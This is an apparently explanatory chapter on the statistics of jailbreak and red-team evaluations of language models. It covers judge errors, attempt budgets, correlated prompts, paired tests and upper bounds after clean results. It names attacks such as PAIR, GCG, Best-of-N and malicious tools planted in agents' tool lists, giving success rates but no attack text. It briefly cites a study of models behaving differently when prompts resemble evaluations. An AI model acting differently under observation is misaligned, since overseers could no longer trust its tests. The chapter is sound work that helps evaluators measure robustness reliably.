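Picking out the highest and lowest scores exaggerates differences even if nobody runs a significance test. Imagine fifteen chatbots that all have a true attack success rate of 30%, each tested on its own 50 prompts. On average, the lowest observed rate will be about 19% and the highest about 41%. A comparison of those two alone would give h ≈ 0.49 and p ≈ 0.015, although the chatbots are equally robust. (Using the same prompts for every chatbot usually reduces the spread, because they tend to fail on the same ones.)

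The same reasoning can show when a gap is too large to be luck. With 117 scenarios per system, chance alone would typically separate the best and worst of fifteen systems by at most about 16 points, far less than the 84-point gap between computer-use agents.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this "winner's curse" on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%. They repeatedly drew random samples of 268 tasks and re-ranked the models on each one. They measured how far each sample's winner scored above its own result on all 500 tasks, then scaled the excess down to match the full test. By this estimate, the leaders' scores were 0.9 points too high. The leaderboard's record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

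Across 14 benchmarks, the first-place model's score was too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points. Xu and colleagues tested their correction by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the winner's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73.

The bias shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of prompts, so it would be about three times as large with 50 prompts as with 500. That is still too small to explain a difference of tens of points, but it could easily determine which of several similar defences ranks first. A team can avoid the problem by retesting the top-ranked defence on fresh prompts.

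### A pilot effect that disappeared

In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) describes an effect that looked large in a pilot and almost vanished with more data. Zhou asked whether language models with similar average toxicity could differ in how extreme their worst outputs were, and measured this with the tail index, which is near zero if extreme scores quickly become rare and higher if they don't.

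In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou compared a small model with and without random noise added to its internal representation of the input. The tail index was 0.69 without the noise and 0.97 with it, a difference of 0.28. Zhou had set 0.10 as the smallest difference worth reporting. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

The pilot had much less data than its 2,000 prompts suggest, because Zhou estimated the tail index from only the top 5% of scores, or 100 outputs per condition. The standard error of a difference between two tail indices is about

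(1 + ξ)·√(2/n)

where ξ is the tail index and n is the number of outputs above the threshold. For the pilot this is about 0.26, so the difference was only about one standard error from zero. A test of whether the assumed distribution fitted the data gave no warning, since all the pilot conditions passed it. What caught the problem was a rule, fixed before the larger runs, that required at least 500 outputs above the threshold. The larger run doesn't show that the true difference is zero, because its standard error was still about 0.07, but it does rule out anything close to 0.28.

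The values near 0.9 were misleading too, because the apparent heavy tails came from the scoring scale. The toxicity scores were probabilities, so the worst outputs clustered just below 1 and distorted the estimate. When Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no upper limit, and looked at the top 1%, the tail indices of all four models tested were between −0.18 and 0.

### Seven models and two judges

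More data would not have corrected the main error in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026). Niloy and Rahaman sent the same 250 attack prompts to each of seven open-weight chatbots. Their main judge was a language model, and they counted a response as a successful attack if the judge found it fully or partially harmful.

Of the 21 possible pairs of chatbots, 14 differed significantly, without correction for multiple comparisons. If all seven chatbots were equally robust, about one pair would differ significantly by chance, so chance could explain some of the 14 but not all of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here from 0.05 to 0.0024. Nine pairs meet that threshold in an ordinary two-proportion test on the published rates. Six of the nine involve Mistral-7B,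 against which 62.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 17.2% to 30.8% for the others. The data therefore show clearly that Mistral-7B did worst, but they are much weaker evidence for the order of the other six.

Niloy and Rahaman also used a rule-based keyword judge with a minimum response length of 50 characters. Under this judge, attacks succeeded 40.8% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 16.8% on Llama-3-8B. The difference has z ≈ 5.9, and even the lower confidence limit implies about 98% power, so it easily passes Schimmack's cautious test. Under the language-model judge, the rates were 18.4% and 17.2% (p = 0.73).

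The main cause was that the rule matched only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals written with curly ones. At least 49 of the 102 "successes" on Llama-3.1-8B were such refusals. Without them, the success rate falls to 21.2%, and the difference from Llama-3-8B is no longer significant.

The language-model judge may still be inaccurate. Niloy and Rahaman had not validated it against human labels, and a non-expert who did a preliminary check found much less harm than the judge did. It was given only the first 500 characters of each response, and it was the same model as one of the seven chatbots under test. The result also depends on how success is defined. Across all seven chatbots, the judge rated 29.1% of responses at least partially harmful but only 2.6% fully harmful.

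### How judge errors change a success rate

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. The translation attack of Nguyen and colleagues scored 96.0% under keyword matching, 62.7% under a trained classifier and 2.7% under a language-model judge. It ranked first of eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, but last under the language model. The classifier was stricter than the language model on another attack, DeepInception, with a success rate of 0% compared with 37.3%.

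Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong. For that, researchers need trusted labels, usually from people, which let them estimate the judge's sensitivity (the TPR in the formula of Chouldechova and colleagues) and its specificity, the share of real failures that it correctly rejects (1 − FPR). For a true success rate of p, that formula becomes

observed rate = sensitivity·p + (1 − specificity)·(1 − p)

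If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on two attacks, the expected gap between their observed success rates is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). That factor can't exceed 1, so on average the judge's errors can shrink a gap but can't create one between equally successful attacks. A false gap arises when the judge's error rates differ between the two attacks.

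Overall accuracy is a poor measure of these errors. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels. On a set of 330 responses that contained no refusals, the judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench was right 85.5% of the time. But only 64.7% of the responses it flagged as successful jailbreaks had actually succeeded. The published figures imply that it flagged 85 responses, 55 of them correctly, and missed 18 successful jailbreaks, which gives a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 88%.

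The judge nevertheless reported an overall success rate close to the true one, 26% against 22%, because most of its errors cancelled out. They would not cancel if successes were rarer. With the same error rates and a true success rate of 1%, the judge would report about 12%. The best of the six judges wrongly counted 3.9% of failed attempts as successes, so it would report a success rate of about 4% for an attack that never worked.

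This is a particular problem for tests of robust models. The lowest success rates Pal found for plain requests were 1.8%. If the judge detected 90% of real successes and wrongly counted just 1% of failures as successes, the true rate would be 0.9%, and about half the recorded successes would be mistakes. Under the same assumptions, a difference between small and large models in how much the templates weakened them shrinks from 0.33 to 0.03 in log-odds.

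Pal's broader finding, that small models are easier to attack, is better supported. When Pal counted every incoherent reply as a failed attack, the attack success rate still averaged about 40% for the small models other than Phi-3.5-mini and about 16% for the large models. The judge probably didn't cause that gap, but the small models ran in compressed form, which may have weakened them.

### When judges make different errors on different responses

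*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found judges to be much less accurate than Mu did. It compared four judges with 6,642 human labels, covering five attacks on four open-weight models. In a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were often little better than guessing. The classifier from the benchmark HarmBench was right 45% of the time on one model's responses to direct requests, whereas in Mu's tests it was among the better judges, with 88.3% accuracy on one dataset.

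Much of this conflict may come from how the researchers chose the responses. People labelled only those that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge, so "coin flip" describes performance on suspicious responses rather than on all responses. Among the flagged responses, people rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% of the apparent successes were real. (The paper prints these percentages the wrong way round.)

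A judge's error rates therefore depend on the responses it sees, and attacks and defences change those responses. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of a model's outputs could raise the share of harmful responses that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. If half of all attacks truly succeed, an increase that large would lower the observed success rate by 12 points, so a defence that changed only the model's style could appear to work. Errors can also make a safe model look unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges frequently mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made that mistake with other models.

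Suppose two attacks each truly succeed on 20% of prompts. Attack A produces ordinary text, on which the judge has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity. Attack B often produces confused text full of alarming words. The judge still recognises 90% of real successes, but its specificity falls to 60%. The expected observed rates are

Attack A: 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.03 × 0.80 = 20.4%

Attack B: 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 50.0%

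With 200 prompts per attack, this false gap gives h = 0.63 and z ≈ 6.3, and power is about 99% even at the lower confidence limit.

Researchers who know the error rates for each attack can correct the observed rates by solving the formula for p:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives a corrected rate of 20% for both attacks, but the judge's error rates are also estimates. If the researchers estimated the error rates for Attack B from 100 human-labelled successes and 100 human-labelled failures, the 95% interval for its corrected rate would be roughly 20% ± 21 points. Using 2,000 prompts instead of 200 would only narrow it to ± 16 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the judge's error rates, so at that point more human labels would help more than more prompts.

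### Attempt budgets and false successes

The number of attempts can change a ranking even with the same judge. On the Vicuna model, Nguyen and colleagues first measured success rates of 64% for an attack that rewrites requests and 32% for DeepInception. They then allowed DeepInception five responses per request instead of one, and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one. The rewriting attack's rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%. Because the rewriting attack lost starting points as well as attempts, the experiment can't show how much of the reversal came from the number of attempts alone.

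More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed responses as successes, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 39.5% of requests with 50 tries at each (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, found that observed success rates rose as they sampled up to five responses per request, mostly by about the third. They conclude that tests with a single response underestimate how vulnerable models are. That is plausible, but they labelled responses with simple automated rules, and accumulating false positives would produce a similar curve.

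Some of the increase is probably real. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. When the model answered each request once, none succeeded under any of the three judges. When it answered each request 100 times, the share with at least one success was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the language-model judge. An informal check by hand found a share of about 42%. Repetition had exposed a real weakness, but keyword matching made it look more than twice as large as the hand check did.

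The effect can be even stronger for Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that were truly harmful. This correction can understate an attack's success when a request has several flagged responses, since only one of them needs to be truly harmful. If each has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, ten flagged responses will include at least one harmful response 92% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

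A judge needs a very low false-positive rate if each request gets many attempts and no human checks the results. With 50 independent attempts per request, it could mark only about 0.1% of failed responses as successes if false successes are to stay below 5% of requests. The lowest false-positive rate in Mu's comparison was 3.9%.

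## How many independent observations a study contains

Even with a perfect judge, a team can badly overstate its power by entering the wrong n. Suppose it sends 20 harmful prompts to a chatbot 50 times each. If the chatbot nearly always treats a given prompt the same way, the 1,000 responses provide little more information than 20 would, one per prompt.

The standard error in the power formula shrinks with √n, which is correct only if the trials are independent. If a dataset has 50 prompts per arm and someone accidentally includes every row four times, the calculated standard error halves, and the calculated power to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 10% rate rises from 29% to 81%, even though the copies add no information. Treating correlated trials as independent is a milder version of the same mistake.

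### Trial units and the claims they support

The trial unit is what a study counts as one observation. The right unit depends on the claim, because it is whatever a team would have to sample again to retest the claim.

| Trial unit | What changes in an independent repeat | Claim it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response | The model's random choice of words | How often this prompt succeeds on this model |
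| Prompt | The harmful request | How often this attack succeeds on requests of this kind |
| Template family | The pattern that the prompts share | Whether a style of attack works beyond the templates tested |
| Training seed | The starting weights and order of training data | Whether a training method makes models more robust |
| Model | The whole system | Whether a defence protects models in general |
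| Attack campaign | The attacker's entire effort, from the beginning | How often an attacker of this kind gets through |

Sampling more responses to each prompt makes the result for that prompt more reliable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on each prompt under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. The verdict on a single response agreed with the majority verdict for 92.5% of prompts, and using three responses raised agreement to 95%.

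Extra answers per question can't replace extra questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers questions whose chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With K answers per question, the variance of the average score is (1 + 2/K)/3 times what it is with one answer. Two answers cut the variance by a third, and an infinite number would cut it by two thirds, the same reduction as tripling the number of questions.

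According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, an expert who sends a hundred probes in an attack campaign, adapting each one to the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or seed and carrying nothing over. Likewise, Nugent and Deng's sample size was the number of training seeds, not the 150 million queries. For claims about models in general, variation between models matters more than variation between any of these smaller units.

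### Four flagged prompts in the Claude 2 model card

A company can report exact counts without making clear what it treats as one trial. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cites as an example Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes the model's testing. Across 328 held-out prompts, the model gave four responses judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt is one trial, the rate is 1.2%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

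However, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. Four is the number of flagged prompts, so dividing it by 1,640 would mix two units. Users receive individual responses, but the rate per response can't be calculated because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. It mentions that one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its samples, which suggests that responses to the same prompt were correlated.

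If a flag meant at least one harmful response among the five, the total number of harmful responses was between 4 and 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses. If Anthropic flagged prompts by their average score, the other 324 prompts could also have produced some harmful responses, so the total could fall outside that range.

### The design effect

Suppose a family contains m prompts, each result has variance σ², and any two results in the family have correlation ρ. The variance of their average includes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, all divided by m²:

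variance = (σ²/m) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first factor is the variance for independent results. The second is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. Dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, every prompt counts in full. If ρ is 1, each family counts as one prompt.

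If a study uses 500 prompts in 20 families of 25, with a within-family correlation of ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 500 prompts carry about as much information as 147 independent ones. A correlation of 0.1 reflects large differences between families. With an average success rate of 20%, the families' own rates have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points.

The table shows the power to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 10% rate, with ρ = 0.1 and different families in each arm:

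| Prompts per arm | Design effect | Effective sample size | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500, all independent | 1 | 500 | 99% |
| 500, in 100 families of 5 | 1.4 | 357 | 97% |
| 500, in 20 families of 25 | 3.4 | 147 | 68% |
| 5,000, in 20 families of 250 | 25.9 | 193 | 80% |

Writing 4,500 more prompts from the same 20 templates helps less than spreading the original 500 over 100 templates. With 20 templates and a within-template correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 20/0.1 = 200, however many prompts are written.

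The same formula applies to the earlier comparison of role-play and fake-emergency jailbreaks, which used five templates per style and 200 requests per template. There, ρ was 0.09 and the design effect was about 19, so each style's 1,000 responses were equivalent to only about 53 independent ones.

### Correlations that researchers have measured

The size of ρ varies widely between benchmarks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it on two ordinary ones. In GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each school maths template, ρ within templates was about 0.74. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score across random selections was 2.7 points. With 100 problems from ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and a 95% confidence interval that assumed independence contained the true score only 51% of the time. In SWE-bench Verified, which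 draws its software tasks from 12 code repositories, ρ within repositories was only about 0.04.

The simple formula is approximate. For ten templates, it predicted a 2.8-fold increase in the standard deviation, but Qiu measured a 3.5-fold increase on held-out problems. The comparison design had included much of a small pool of templates, which made its scores unusually stable. Once Qiu accounted for this, the predictions were accurate.

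In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) grouped adversarial prompts with similar meanings from Garak, a security testing toolkit. They estimate that standard methods overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Their calculation counts each group as one sample, so it undercounts independent samples if prompts within a group differ in difficulty. Some of their corrected intervals are narrower than the uncorrected ones because the corrected intervals describe uncertainty about the groups in the benchmark, not about new groups.

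Repeated verdicts from one judge can add almost no information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by the same model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the correlation between ratings (ρ) was between 0.50 and 0.93.

The correction sometimes changes nothing. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for automated judges, includes 250 items built from 50 search topics, and grouping its items by source changed none of its conclusions. In the data for *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), people almost never judged the same prompt twice, and correcting for repeated prompts left the typical standard error unchanged. A team needs an estimate of ρ to tell in advance whether the correction will matter, but robustness papers seldom give one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations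 Can and Cannot Prove* examined nine public safety disclosures for leading models and found none that reported how its trials were correlated.

### Clustered standard errors

A clustered standard error corrects for correlation without requiring a separate estimate of ρ. For each family, the researcher adds up how far the individual scores lie from the overall average, then squares the total. Scores that deviate in the same direction reinforce each other in that total, while unrelated deviations tend to cancel. The standard error is

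(1/n) · √(sum of the squared family totals)

Suppose an attack succeeds on all five prompts in each of two families and on none of the five in each of two others. The overall success rate is 50%, and the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.25/20), or 11 percentage points. Within each family, the deviations from the overall rate sum to 2.5 or −2.5, so the clustered standard error is √(4 × 6.25)/20, or 25 percentage points, the same as for four independent yes/no results.

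On real data, Miller found that clustered standard errors were 1.10 times the naive ones for RACE-H, 1.88 times for MGSM and 3.05 times for DROP. RACE-H and DROP have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM includes each maths problem in several languages. Squaring the ratio for DROP gives a design effect of about 9.

The method needs a reasonable number of families because it estimates the variation between them from the data. Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole families. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten maths templates, 53% with two code repositories and never with one, because a single repository provides no information about how repositories differ. Widening the naive intervals with a value of ρ estimated from earlier data gave coverage of 93% to 98%.

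*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like an evaluation. It had 840 trials but only 20 distinct items, and a result can be fragile with so few clusters. One result on refusals had p = 0.050 with clustered standard errors and p = 0.062 when the researchers resampled items. They sensibly used a test with n = 20 for their main comparisons.

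### Comparing two systems on the same prompts

Correlation can also help. When two systems answer the same prompts, they usually find the same ones difficult, and taking the difference prompt by prompt removes that shared variation:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference, which has the same effect as doubling the number of prompts. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but the formula gives one half.) An unpaired test ignores the correlation, so it usually has less power.

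For instance, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, re-examined OpenAI's claim that o1 was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. They estimated from a published chart that o1 handled 232 of 250 harmless prompts correctly and Sonnet 222. An unpaired test gave p ≈ 0.12, and they concluded that the public data could not support the claim.

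But both models had answered the same 250 prompts. If 14 of o1's 18 mistakes were on prompts that Sonnet also got wrong, the models would disagree on 18 prompts, with o1 right on 14 and Sonnet right on 4. The exact version of McNemar's test would then give p ≈ 0.03. If their mistakes hardly overlapped, the paired test would give about the same result as the unpaired one. Readers can't tell from the totals alone how much the mistakes overlapped, so papers should publish results for each prompt.

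Researchers still need to account for families in a paired comparison, and they can do so by applying the clustered formula to the differences instead of the scores. A template's difficulty then cancels out if it is the same for both systems, so the design effect is often smaller for a paired comparison than for either success rate alone. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends this approach to more than two models.

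Repeated runs of the same task should not be counted as independent observations. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, compared two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks. In a single run, one configuration led by 0.054, mostly because of one task. Jarmak then ran every task three times per configuration and averaged the repeats, which gave five paired differences instead of fifteen. The lead shrank to 0.0035 and was not significant, and the task responsible for most of the original lead showed no difference.

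### Small and overlapping datasets

Beyer and colleagues found that common jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some studies use subsets of 40, 50, 100 or 159. A major reason for these small samples is the amount of compute that attacks require. With default settings, the GCG attack runs text through the target model 256,000 times for each prompt.

If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. This interval assumes that the prompts are independent, but prompts in popular datasets such as AdvBench have a very repetitive structure. If the 150 prompts came in families of ten with a within-family correlation of ρ = 0.1, they would provide only as much information as 79 independent prompts, and the margin of error would grow from about 8 percentage points to 11.

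The datasets also overlap. If two benchmarks share prompts, an attack that works on both has passed fewer than two independent tests, and a researcher who pools the benchmarks counts the shared prompts twice. If a study uses a subset of 50 prompts without documenting which ones, a later team can't run its own system on the same prompts and make a paired comparison.

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small datasets make research faster and cheaper and can reveal a sufficiently large effect. Fifty varied prompts are plenty for detecting a fall from 90% to 10%, but fifty rewordings of one request are not, because they are not independent observations.

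### One random seed for 400 test cases

Trials can be correlated even when their prompts have nothing in common. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* describes an example in the software that runs Agent Security Bench, a set of 400 attacks on AI agents. Each attack adds a malicious tool to the agent's list of tools, and a random seed determines the order of the list. Some agents tend to choose whichever tool comes first. Changing the seed altered up to 17% of an agent's verdicts, but its overall success rate moved by at most five points because most of the changes cancelled out.

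If cases vary independently, the amount of noise follows from how often two runs disagree. For a case with success probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one result. The variance of the success rate over C cases is therefore

(share of cases on which two runs disagree) / (2C)

For Llama-3.1-8B, runs with different random tool orders disagreed on 13.6% of the cases, which implies a standard deviation of 1.3 points for one run.

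The benchmark used one seed to order the tools in all 400 cases. Across seven agents, the actual variance was 1.7 times the predicted variance. Simulations of independent cases produced a ratio at least that high only 1.6% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the tools with a separate random key for each case, the ratio was 0.9. By the design-effect formula, an average correlation of only about 0.002 between cases can produce a ratio of 1.7, because each case is correlated with 399 others.

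A researcher can avoid assuming that cases are independent by treating each whole run as one observation. The study's randomisation test does this. With six runs per arm, it compares the observed difference with the differences from all 924 ways of dividing the twelve runs into two groups. It found small planted effects far more often than McNemar's test did on one run per arm, but it also had six times as much data.

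The choice of unit changed whether one of the study's results was significant. Sorting the tools in alphabetical rather than reverse alphabetical order raised the attack success rate against three agents by 6.5 to 18.8 points. All three increases were significant with the 400 cases as units, but only two were with the benchmark's ten scenarios as units.

### Repeated attacks and repeated verdicts

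In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied how much jailbreak results change when repeated. They ran four attacks against five open-weight models, with two automated judges and five random seeds. They also varied how many harmful verdicts in a row the judge had to return for an attack to count as successful.

Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The rate for PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt, fell from 96% to 80%. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, which removes most of its randomness, the number of verdicts made no difference. Under the ten-verdict rule, one attack succeeded 32% of the time at a temperature of 1, compared with 86% at zero.

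Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that relying on a single verdict inflates success rates. The judge's randomness clearly matters, but requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row measures something different. A response that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time will meet that requirement only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so if the response is truly harmful, the stricter rule usually misses it. The experiment had no human labels to show which rule was more accurate.

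Success rates mostly varied by up to 20 points between seeds, but by 50 points in one configuration. The main text attributes part of the 50-point spread to a test set of only ten prompts, where one changed result moves the rate by ten points. Chance could explain most of the smaller spreads too. With ten independent prompts and a true success rate of 90%, the highest and lowest of five seeds would typically differ by about 22 points.

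The appendix, however, calculates confidence intervals as if there were 5,000 trials, from 1,000 prompts with five seeds each. Ten prompts with five seeds each would give only 50 trials, which fits the published rates of 96%, 86%, 80% and 32%, since all are multiples of 2%. For a success rate of 80%, the interval would be 79% to 81% with 5,000 independent trials but 67% to 89% with 50. Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the five attacks on each prompt as independent. If results for the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 50 trials would provide about as much information as 17 independent ones.

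## What a test with no observed failures can support

Defenders most want to report that every attack failed, but the usual formulas don't work in that case. With no successes in n attempts, the observed success rate is 0, so the standard error √(0 × 1/n) is also 0, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0 whether the team made ten attempts or ten million.

### Upper bounds and the rule of three

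A better method is to ask which true success rates would make a clean result surprising. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls as p rises, and it reaches 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of n independent attacks succeeds, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true success rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

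In the study of attacks on AI agents' memory, some defences let through none of 40 attacks. The upper bound on the attack's success rate is then 7.2%, so it could still work one time in fourteen. At that rate, an attacker with ten independent tries would get through at least once 53% of the time. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) gives 8.8% for another result of 0 in 40 because it uses a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% in each tail. No failures on 520 prompts gives a bound of 0.57%, and none on 2,100 gives 0.14%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29 clean trials as the number needed for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

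The bound is only the highest rate consistent with the data. Drug regulators use the rule of three to assign frequencies to side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

For medical reviews, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. In robustness work, thoroughness includes the judge's sensitivity. If the judge recognises only 75% of successful attacks, the bound for 520 prompts must be divided by 0.75, which raises it from 0.57% to 0.77%.

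The upper bound also depends on what counts as a trial. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, tested how often its procedure admits a false signal. It found none in 20 components, which gave an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-signal rate, below the 20% tolerance fixed in advance. Counting each component separately under each test regime gave 0 of 54 and a bound of 5.4%, but the paper treats that figure as descriptive only.

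Singh collected results in which AI developers reported no successes on tests of their models' dangerous abilities. OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded in none of 10 attempts at one task, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of 4 reverse-engineering challenges with 30 tries at each, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none of 13 hacking challenges with 5 to 30 tries at each. The formula gives upper bounds of 26%, 53% and 21%. The first is a bound on the success rate of single attempts at that task, while the other two are bounds on the share of similar challenges the model would solve within its allotted tries. Treating Claude's 4 challenges as 120 independent trials would wrongly lower its bound to 2.5%. For four other developers, the claims Singh selected included no denominator, so no bound can be calculated.

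### How far a clean result should shift belief

Bandana Kaur, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under one, the system has an elevated failure rate p. Under the other, it has an acceptable rate rp, where r is a number between 0 and 1. With r = 0.5, for example, an acceptable system fails half as often. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result on n prompts if the rate is elevated, divided by its probability if the rate is acceptable:

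Λ₀ = ((1 − p)/(1 − rp))ⁿ

The new odds of elevated risk are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ₀, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged and a ratio of 0.1 divides them by ten.

With 520 prompts and r = 0.5, an elevated rate of 1% gives Λ₀ = 0.07, so someone who started at even odds should now put the probability that the system has elevated risk at 7%. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, Λ₀ is 0.77, and the same person should lower that probability only from 50% to 44%.

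To find the sample size in advance, let τ be the factor by which the team wants to multiply the odds. Setting Λ₀ equal to τ and solving for n gives

n ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

A tenfold cut (τ = 0.1) with r = 0.5 takes about 460 prompts if the elevated rate is 1%, 4,600 if it is 0.1% and 46,000 if it is 0.01%. Kaur derives τ from how bad each kind of mistake is. If deploying an unsafe system is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, τ should be 1/(L × prior odds). With L = 100 and even odds, τ is 0.01, and the test takes 915 prompts at an elevated rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

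The formula also gives a failure rate below which testing can't help. If a team can afford at most N independent trials, the lowest elevated rate for which a clean result can achieve τ is

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r))

With 100,000 trials and r = 0.5, a test with no failures cannot even halve the odds (τ = 0.5) unless the elevated rate is at least 0.0014%, or one failure in about 72,000 prompts. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for rarer harms.

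This conclusion doesn't depend much on the choice of r = 0.5. If an acceptable system never failed (r = 0), the required sample would only halve. Although the test is uninformative about the two rates being compared, a test with no failures on 100,000 prompts still rules out failure rates above about 0.003%, which would matter a lot to someone who had feared a rate of 0.1%.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. For 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 1%, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both results favour the acceptable system at that rate, because a system with elevated risk would fail 5.2 times on average. A single failure favours elevated risk but carries less evidence than a clean result only when the elevated rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

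### Comparing two systems and bounding one

Kaur applied these calculations to eight test suites, including XSTest, which measures unnecessary refusals, and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test. The only inputs were each suite's size and a set of assumed failure rates, so the results reflect sample size, not prompt quality. Four of the suites illustrate the range, with the upper bounds and the chances of observing no failures calculated from the formulas above.

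| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1% | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 0.1% | Upper bound after a clean result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 8.1% | 77.9% | 1.19% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 1.8% | 67.0% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.14% |

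Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to bound the failure rate below 1% when a test finds no failures. None of the eight is large enough to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power, which would take about 3,679 prompts per arm with a one-sided test. (The earlier figure of 4,670 was for a two-sided test.)

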